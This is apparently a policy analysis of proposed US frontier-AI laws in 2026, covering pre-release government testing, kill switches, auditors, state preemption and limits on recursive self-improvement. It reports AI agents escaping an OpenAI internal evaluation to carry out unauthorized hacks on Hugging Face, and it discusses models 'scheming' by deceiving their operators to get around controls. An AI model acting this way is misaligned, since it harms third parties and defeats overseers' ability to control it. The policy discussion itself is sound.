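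Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and those audits are still useful, but they are regulated by law. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors of listed companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, making an independent board committee responsible for hiring auditors, and creating a regulator to inspect their work. The accord includes a similar committee but doesn't say that the committee must choose the auditor, and it has no equivalent of the consulting ban or the inspections. So the critics are right that company-paid audits can't replace law, although a law could make good use of them.

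The committee is also only as independent as the board it comes from. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. At Nvidia, Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Directors who expect such lobbying may hesitate to act on an auditor's warning about a product the White House wants released.

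California has proposed the legal framework that the accord lacks. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The hardest part may be deciding when an emergency has begun, since a mistaken shutdown would cut off every customer who relies on the model. Most of this would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January. But he has already signed AB 1405, which addresses the auditor problem directly by creating a state register of AI auditors and setting standards for their independence.

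## Bills that would give security agencies access before release

Neither the White House accord nor the June executive order requires developers to let the government test their models. Three bills in Congress would require developers to give the Energy Department or the NSA access to their most capable models. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down after something has gone wrong. All four bills were still in committee at the latest reports, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

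### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, eight months before the executive order. It would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's later framework. A threshold based on computing power can miss a dangerous model, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which could easily take longer than building the next model.

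A developer would have to take part in a testing programme and, on request, give the department whatever it needed to run the programme. That could include the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run a copy of the model. The bill would bar a developer from releasing a covered model, even as a free download, unless it was complying. Fines would start at $1 million a day.

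The department would run classified tests, using red teams about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give the developer a report on the risks. It would test for a far wider range of risks than CAISI does. Besides weapons, threats to infrastructure and loss of control, the bill lists "scheming", in which a model deceives the people who run it, and damage to civil liberties, competition and the job market. Blumenthal cites the job market as one reason for the bill. But nuclear laboratories have no special knowledge of employment, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a model's effect on jobs before people have used it.

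The ban on release depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on the test results, so a developer that had supplied everything could release a model that did terribly in the tests. Biometric Update overstates the scheme by calling it pre-market approval. However, the bill doesn't define what taking part involves or give the department a deadline, so an Energy Secretary who wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more material.

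Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. The bill makes this likely because it would require the department to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommendations on licensing. Officials would also have to prepare options, possibly including nationalisation, in case the tests suggested that "artificial superintelligence" was likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no new money, so the laboratories would presumably have to take people off other work. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

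### Warner's 21 days

Mark Warner, a Democratic U.S. senator from Virginia, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on 21 July 2026. The bill, usually called the Secure AI Act, sets no computing threshold. It would cover a model that performs very well, "or could be modified to" do so, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health and safety. This definition could cover a small but dangerous model that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would miss, but developers would find it much harder to know whether their models were covered.

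A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would work out how to test for such capabilities. NIST, the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, CISA and the NSA would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need security clearances and have to disclose their financial interests publicly. Unlike the executive order, the bill would mostly separate setting the standard from testing models against it.

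The developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center the model's weights and all the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The NSA would have to open a secure test-bed where companies that run critical infrastructure could try unreleased models against their own systems. It would then share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". Because these actions would be voluntary, a developer could learn that its model would be very useful to foreign hackers and still release it on schedule.

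The bill requires access rather than testing, although Mark Warner's office (2026) describes it as creating a mandatory testing environment. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The firm notes that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, who would settle a disagreement about the results, or how a company would take part in a classified review.

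The fine for failing to give access would be at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so a developer that skipped the review would keep paying until the NSA produced it. Before taking action, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, but a developer that had already published the weights couldn't withdraw it.

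Over a full year, Warner's minimum fine would total $36.5 million, compared with $365 million under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A large developer in a hurry might simply pay the smaller sum. Courts could go above the minimum, but Warner's bill doesn't explain when they should.

AIP's science policy tracker page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, lists no co-sponsors for the bill. PolicySoup's page on the bill, *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents and risks*, shows it in the Senate Commerce Committee. In July, King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

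### The American AI Security Act and late reviews

On the day Trump signed the executive order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He announced a bill, the American AI Security Act, in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

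MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers of "covered foundation models" would have to give the NSA access, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before a model's first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk gives no figure for the threshold or the penalties. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

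After a bad test result, the NSA would have more power than under the Senate bills. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, for example by adding stronger safeguards against questions about nerve agents. This requirement comes close to licensing, though Gottheimer says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

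A default in the bill partly supports him. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once by another 30. If the government didn't complete the process in time, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas under an ordinary licensing law it would have to keep waiting. An agency therefore couldn't block a model indefinitely by delaying its review.

American merger law has used a similar waiting period for decades. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and generally wait 30 days, then may complete the deal if nobody has objected. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, and the second 30-day period usually starts only when the companies have supplied them. Without a similar rule, a developer with something to hide could delay answering the NSA's questions until the review period ended.

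The default has another weakness. The most capable models will probably take the longest to test, so they are the most likely to be released before their review is finished. The NSA could prevent this by issuing cautious recommendations just before the deadline, based on what it had learned so far. If the reasons were classified, a developer would have trouble arguing that the recommendations were unnecessary. In merger cases, companies often agree to give officials extra time because refusing may bring a lawsuit. AI developers might well do the same, and the deadline would then protect them less than it appears to.

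### A model due out on 1 March 2027

The table shows when the government would get a covered model planned for release on 1 March 2027 if all three access bills were already law. It assumes that each review starts on the day of access. Only the executive order's voluntary scheme exists now.

| Rule | Date of government access | Condition for release on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | 31 December 2026 to allow for a 60-day review, or 30 January 2027 for a 30-day one | The developer has carried out the NSA's recommendations, or the review is late |
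| Executive Order 14409 | 30 January 2027 at the earliest, if the developer agrees | None |
| Secure AI Act | 8 February 2027 at the latest | The developer gave access on time and registered the model with NIST |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Whenever the Energy Department asks | The developer has complied with the programme |

The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the date in the table is correct only if they get it on 1 March. If they got it on 15 February, the government's access could begin on 16 January.

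Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that waited until 30 January to submit its model would risk a review lasting until 31 March if the NSA used its extension. Even a developer that submitted on 31 December might receive the recommendations on the morning of the launch and then need weeks to carry them out. A prudent company would therefore submit earlier in December, possibly before it had finished training the model. Any substantial change after that could require another review, so the company would in effect have to finish the model more than two months before selling it. For developers that release new models every few weeks, this is a bigger burden than the 30-day figure suggests.

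Warner's rule is much easier to plan for because the NSA's findings cannot change the release date. It would also give testers less than half the time that a full review under Gottheimer's bill would allow.

### The kill switch and the Hugging Face breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers to be able to cut off users and shut a system down, and to report serious incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. It wouldn't require them to hand over their models, so it sets no deadline for doing so before release.

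The bill would cover systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at current cloud-computing prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. As computing gets cheaper, a model could drop below the first threshold without becoming less dangerous, although the department would have to update the definitions every year. The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

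After determining that an incident had occurred, the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA, could order a company to suspend particular users, stop the model or take other proportionate action. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying the order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

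The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. These provisions would give companies a clearer route of appeal than Anthropic had in June, though a business that depended on the model could suffer a good deal before a court ruled.

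The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. On 6 August Lieu urged Congress to pass it that year because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies", according to Ted Lieu's office (2026). Yet the bill might not cover the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, and the model was unreleased.

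The model's unreleased status is probably the smaller obstacle. Under the text, whether a company is covered depends on its sales to third parties, and OpenAI would almost certainly qualify through the products it already sells. The shutdown rules then apply to any of that company's "covered technology", a term that depends on computing cost, not release.

The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. Homeland Security could argue that the exercise stopped being red-teaming once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's systems were outside OpenAI's environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the agents were still undergoing a structured test. Both readings are defensible, and officials would have to choose between them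 in an emergency.

The breach would also have to match one of the bill's definitions of an incident. It killed nobody, so unless it caused $100 million in damage, the best match would be a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so the company could claim that it had intended the goal but not the target.

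Congress could fix most of this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. That would still exempt ordinary red-teaming exercises but would cover an escape. But a shutdown order would have come too late for Hugging Face, because Homeland Security wouldn't have known during the attack which company to send it to. The department could still have ordered OpenAI afterwards not to run the same agents again.

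Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill. On 26 November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the January deadline.

### Security agencies as testers

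Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He is right about the clearances, since some weapons tests depend on classified information.

But that knowledge is spread over several agencies. The NSA specializes in hacking and codes, while the Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons and some of the world's most capable supercomputers. Neither is an obvious choice to judge whether a model has correctly explained how to grow a pathogen. The American AI Security Act would still have the NSA assess biological risks, so the agency would have to borrow experts, much as CAISI does through the TRAINS Taskforce. The need for secret knowledge is a good reason to use government testers, but it doesn't show that an intelligence agency should be in charge of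 them.

The NSA could also use the models in its own hacking operations. Warner's access rule would give the agency the weights without limiting how it uses them or requiring it to delete them. For three weeks, the agency could have a hacking tool that most defenders lacked. The test-bed for infrastructure companies would help offset this advantage if the NSA admitted enough of them.

If the NSA tested the model on the developer's own servers, the developer's staff might see classified questions. With its own copy, the agency could keep the questions private and also remove the safeguards by retraining the model, but there would be a second place from which someone could steal the weights. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA. Attackers used one of them in WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted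 British hospitals in May 2017. A law could require the agency to keep the weights in an isolated facility and destroy them after the review, with little harm to the testing.

Classified reviews are also difficult to challenge. This matters less under Warner's bill, because a developer can ignore NSA guidance it doubts. Under the American AI Security Act, however, release could depend on advice whose reasons the developer isn't cleared to read. The company would have no practical way to show that the agency had made a mistake unless, for example, its cleared engineers could attend the review or a judge could examine the secret evidence in private.

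Foreign customers may also object, and some governments would be uneasy about buying models that an American intelligence agency had examined first. In July, after the White House restricted new models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to a Reuters report that Politico cites. However, these governments already depend on models that Washington can block under export-control law, and a statute with published deadlines and appeals would at least make Washington's actions easier to predict.

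Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, says that testing before deployment is important "but it is not enough". He wants lawmakers to add a system for reporting harmful events. The Kill Switch Act would require the largest companies to file such reports, and Warner's bill would have NIST collect voluntary reports.

The Secure AI Act and the American AI Security Act both tie the government's access to a planned release, so they could miss intrusions that happen during earlier testing, as the summer's did. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to covering that period, because its definition of a developer includes a company that has taken steps to begin a training run. The Energy Department could argue that this definition entitles it to ask for material before the model is finished.

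## Bills that would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department

Three other bills would create a permanent regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising her FRONTIER Act in the House, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both House Democrats, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. All three would have the regulator set up a system of evaluations and would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues compared the bills on 4 December 2026 and thought the SAFE AI Act was the strongest.

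| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The government must approve the model first | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
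| Stage | Summary published on 19 November | Introduced by 4 December | Draft text published on 2 December |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government approves to check a developer's models or safety practices. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, although in June the bill that FRONTIER developed from would have frozen much of what the states were doing.

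### The June draft and the state laws

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the executive order. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. It would also have established CAISI by statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A president could no longer have abolished the centre by revoking an order, but could still have pressed the Secretary to appoint a compliant director.

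In some respects the draft went further than the state laws it copied. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that an event could count as a "critical safety incident" without causing actual harm, so companies would have had to report some near misses. But the definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include.

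In exchange, the draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would have stayed in force. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have preempted a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

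California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A three-year freeze beginning early in 2027 would have cancelled Illinois's first two rounds of audits.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to its preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it gave too little protection to justify displacing state laws. In its *STATEMENT* (2026), the House Commission on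 AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, is one of the commission's co-chairs.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. That seems fair, because California already required much of what the draft asked of the largest companies. The new federal duties would therefore have added less than they appeared to, while the states would have lost three years in which to respond to new dangers.

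### From a ceiling to a floor

The sponsors then split up the draft, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act (the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act).

The July bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Operations used for later substantial changes to a model would also count, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a company's AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including spending by affiliates, would determine whether it faced the heaviest duties. The June draft used revenue instead. Spending is the better test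 because a laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could still train a dangerous model.

An under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verification organisations, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

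The July preemption was narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, welcomed the change because states would generally keep their authority over how AI is deployed and used. But those three subjects make up most of what the state frontier laws cover. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

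Under the July version of FRONTIER, Utah could have passed only the child-protection parts of a bill proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

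Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying at a debate on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Trahan published the summary of her revised bill on 19 November. The bill would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, "to create a federal floor". A week later, she had not published the bill's text. Obernolte, the Republican who led FRONTIER, had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

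If the federal law required an audit every two years, a state probably could not have required one every year under the July wording, but could under the November wording. A federal minimum that overrides only weaker state laws changes little for companies, because a developer that obeys the federal rule will usually satisfy the weaker state rule too.

It can be hard to tell which of two laws protects people more. A state might require a confidential report to officials within three days of an incident, while federal law requires a public report within 15 days. Officials would receive the state report sooner, but the public would not see it. Developers would have good reason to take such cases to court, and Congress could avoid many of these disputes by saying that a state law stands unless a company cannot obey both laws. In the December debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information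 Center similarly suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let the ordinary rules on conflicting laws settle the rest.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, replied that companies need one consistent national standard. He worries that definitions will differ between states and that the cost to small businesses might lead some to withdraw from a state. His complaint is reasonable for state AI laws in general but much weaker for frontier safety laws, because few small businesses train models with 10²⁶ operations, and companies that do can afford lawyers in several states.

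### Private verifiers or government evaluators

FRONTIER and MONITOR leave the evaluations to private organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes this model, argues that rules written in advance can't keep up with AI. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he calls for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Private organisations could also pay experts more than the government does, which matters when AI developers are trying to hire the same people.

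However, competing verifiers might win business by being easy to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the American government officially recognized the credit rating agencies, but the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid them. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. Government recognition did not prevent this because the agencies' income still depended on the sellers. If Congress uses private verifiers, it could address this problem by adopting Anthropic's idea of paying them from a common fund and assigning some of them at random.

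The July version of FRONTIER would also have verifiers assess companies' practices and how the companies respond to risks they detect. A verifier could do this well without testing a model, so it might miss a danger that the company also missed.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before the company used it internally and before the company released it. Bills whose requirements depend on a planned release would not cover internal use.

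Finding enough government evaluators would be difficult because CAISI would have to keep teams at several companies at once. Its staff would still answer to political appointees, who stopped the centre's public reports in June.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also supports truly independent monitors inside companies, calling them one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He wanted a law to require them at every developer, because otherwise only willing companies would have them. His bill assigns evaluation to verification organisations, which would avoid CAISI's staffing problem but would not settle who pays.

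### Should a model need approval?

MONITOR is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing system. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the law might improve a developer's position, because it could specify what a company had to show and set a deadline for officials.

The best reason for requiring approval is that some releases can't be undone. If officials can only halt a model, they have to notice the danger in time. A late halt still prevents further harm when users reach the model through the developer's servers, but not once the developer has published the weights.

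The main difficulty is deciding what standard a model must meet. Hassabis would not make his tests a condition of release until they were shown to work, and Anthropic's June framework left the power to block models open to debate for a similar reason. A licensing office with poor tests would probably reject any model it had doubts about, because the public would blame it for an attack but hardly notice a useful model that never appeared. Licensing also gives officials leverage over companies they dislike for unrelated reasons, since they might be able to stop a release simply by not issuing a license, whereas FRONTIER would require the government to issue an order and defend it.

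Under a 1938 American law, a new drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the agency, doubted the safety of the sedative thalidomide and kept asking the manufacturer for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and in 1962 Congress required the agency to approve new drugs before they could be sold. The default in the American AI Security Act resembles the 1938 rule, while MONITOR's resembles the 1962 rule. Kelsey's case suggests that an automatic deadline can work if the examiner is stubborn and can restart it, though these are demanding conditions to rely on.

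The SAFE AI Act falls between these positions. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. How much this differs from licensing would depend largely on whether developers could release a model while officials were still deciding.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license AI companies as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, in which an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress and a new approval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities. Having Congress vote on individual companies seems unwise, because a few members could hold up a charter to win an unrelated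 favour. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

### Limiting the pace of AI research

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each generation could then help build the next one faster, perhaps faster than people could test the results.

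The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth is the most direct form of control but the hardest to apply. Regulators would need a measure of capability that stayed valid as models improved. A company also doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so it might discover only afterward that it had broken the limit. It would then be sensible to restrict the model's use until evaluators could assess it properly.

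Inputs are easier to check, because an inspector can count chips and read usage records. CAISI might, for example, limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to research, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford also mention as a possibility for state laws. But better methods let researchers get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would restrain progress less each year.

Human oversight is easy to fake unless the rule requiring it is specific. An engineer who approves 500 experiments a day by clicking a button isn't really overseeing them. A useful rule would specify which decisions need a person, such as starting a large training run or changing the safeguards, and would require the company to record what that person saw. Evaluators based inside the company could then check the records against what actually happened.

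On 30 November, Dario Amodei suggested a simpler rule, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Compliance would be easy to check because the wait is measured in days. If the wait applied to every generation, the rule would allow at most about four to six generations a year, even if training took no time. It would not limit the size of each improvement, and a company could evade it by calling a new model a minor update.

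Like the SAFE AI Act, Amodei's outline includes independent tests, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block unsafe models. He says Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

Critics on the left want to do more than slow AI development. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence". Their summary defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Some people would say that today's models already do so in mathematics or programming, so a court would need a much more precise definition. One advantage of a permanent ban over slowing development is that it aims to prevent an uncontrollable system, rather than only delay when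 one could arrive.

### Liability, and the wait of 18 months

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is an example of such a victim, since it had no contract with OpenAI and no say in how it ran its tests. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator had thought of, but it would do little about a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

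Much would depend on what counts as unintended, and OpenAI could dispute that both in court and under the Kill Switch Act. A hacker's deliberate use of a model to attack someone is a different case, because the model is doing what its user asked.

Breaking the act's rules could bring civil penalties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill would also give the government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. They consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

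If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028. If cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, they would increase fourteenfold over those 18 months. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser to the companies' Standards Authority, thinks there may be a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Others would put the chance far lower, but a bill meant to control recursive self-improvement should take effect before it happens.

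Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators, but companies could start reporting incidents and giving evaluators access within weeks, before the standards are ready. The Commerce Secretary would have an emergency power from the start, but without routine access might learn of an emergency only from news reports or from the company that caused it.

The sponsors can still change the draft. They released the outline to invite comments, and Beyer said they were seeking advice on the text from safety experts. Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December.

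### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. The session ends on 3 January, which leaves little time for either the old or the new version. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

A separate Senate effort has also moved slowly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models, but would override state laws. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would force through their own bill after the election. The most likely Senate bill, from Republican leader John Thune and Democrat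 Amy Klobuchar, seemed a long way from a deal.

The November election made waiting more attractive for Democrats. From January they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Voters seem to care about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so some of these voters may have been thinking of data centres' effect on electricity bills.

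Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump is a larger obstacle. He dismissed the companies' calls for a slowdown in September, called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and still opposes federal legislation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

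There is some Republican support. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and in October Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee handling FRONTIER, endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But an emergency shutdown is much easier to support than a new regulator with evaluators inside companies. Democrats' best chance may be to attach a narrower bill to something Trump wants or can't easily stop, such as the annual defence bill, which he vetoed in December 2020 before Congress overrode him within ten days.

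Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Lieu, now in the party's House leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject any federal standard that stops states from setting stricter rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority. That dispute could decide which bill gets a hearing first.

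The states have become more likely to act. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor Newsom had drafted legislation based on his November proposals and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. The state could use its emergency shutdown power only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature from January to carry out the proposals if lawmakers don't act in time. The June draft would probably have made California wait three years to use such a power over a model still in development, but all three current bills would leave stricter state laws in place.

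## OpenAI's proposal for technical standards led by the United States

American laws reach a foreign developer only if it does business in the United States. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September 2026, asks the American government to lead other countries in writing shared technical standards. These would cover how to measure a frontier model's capabilities, assess its risks and judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with particular attention to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI says that recursive self-improvement is not yet happening without human involvement and should not until it is safe.

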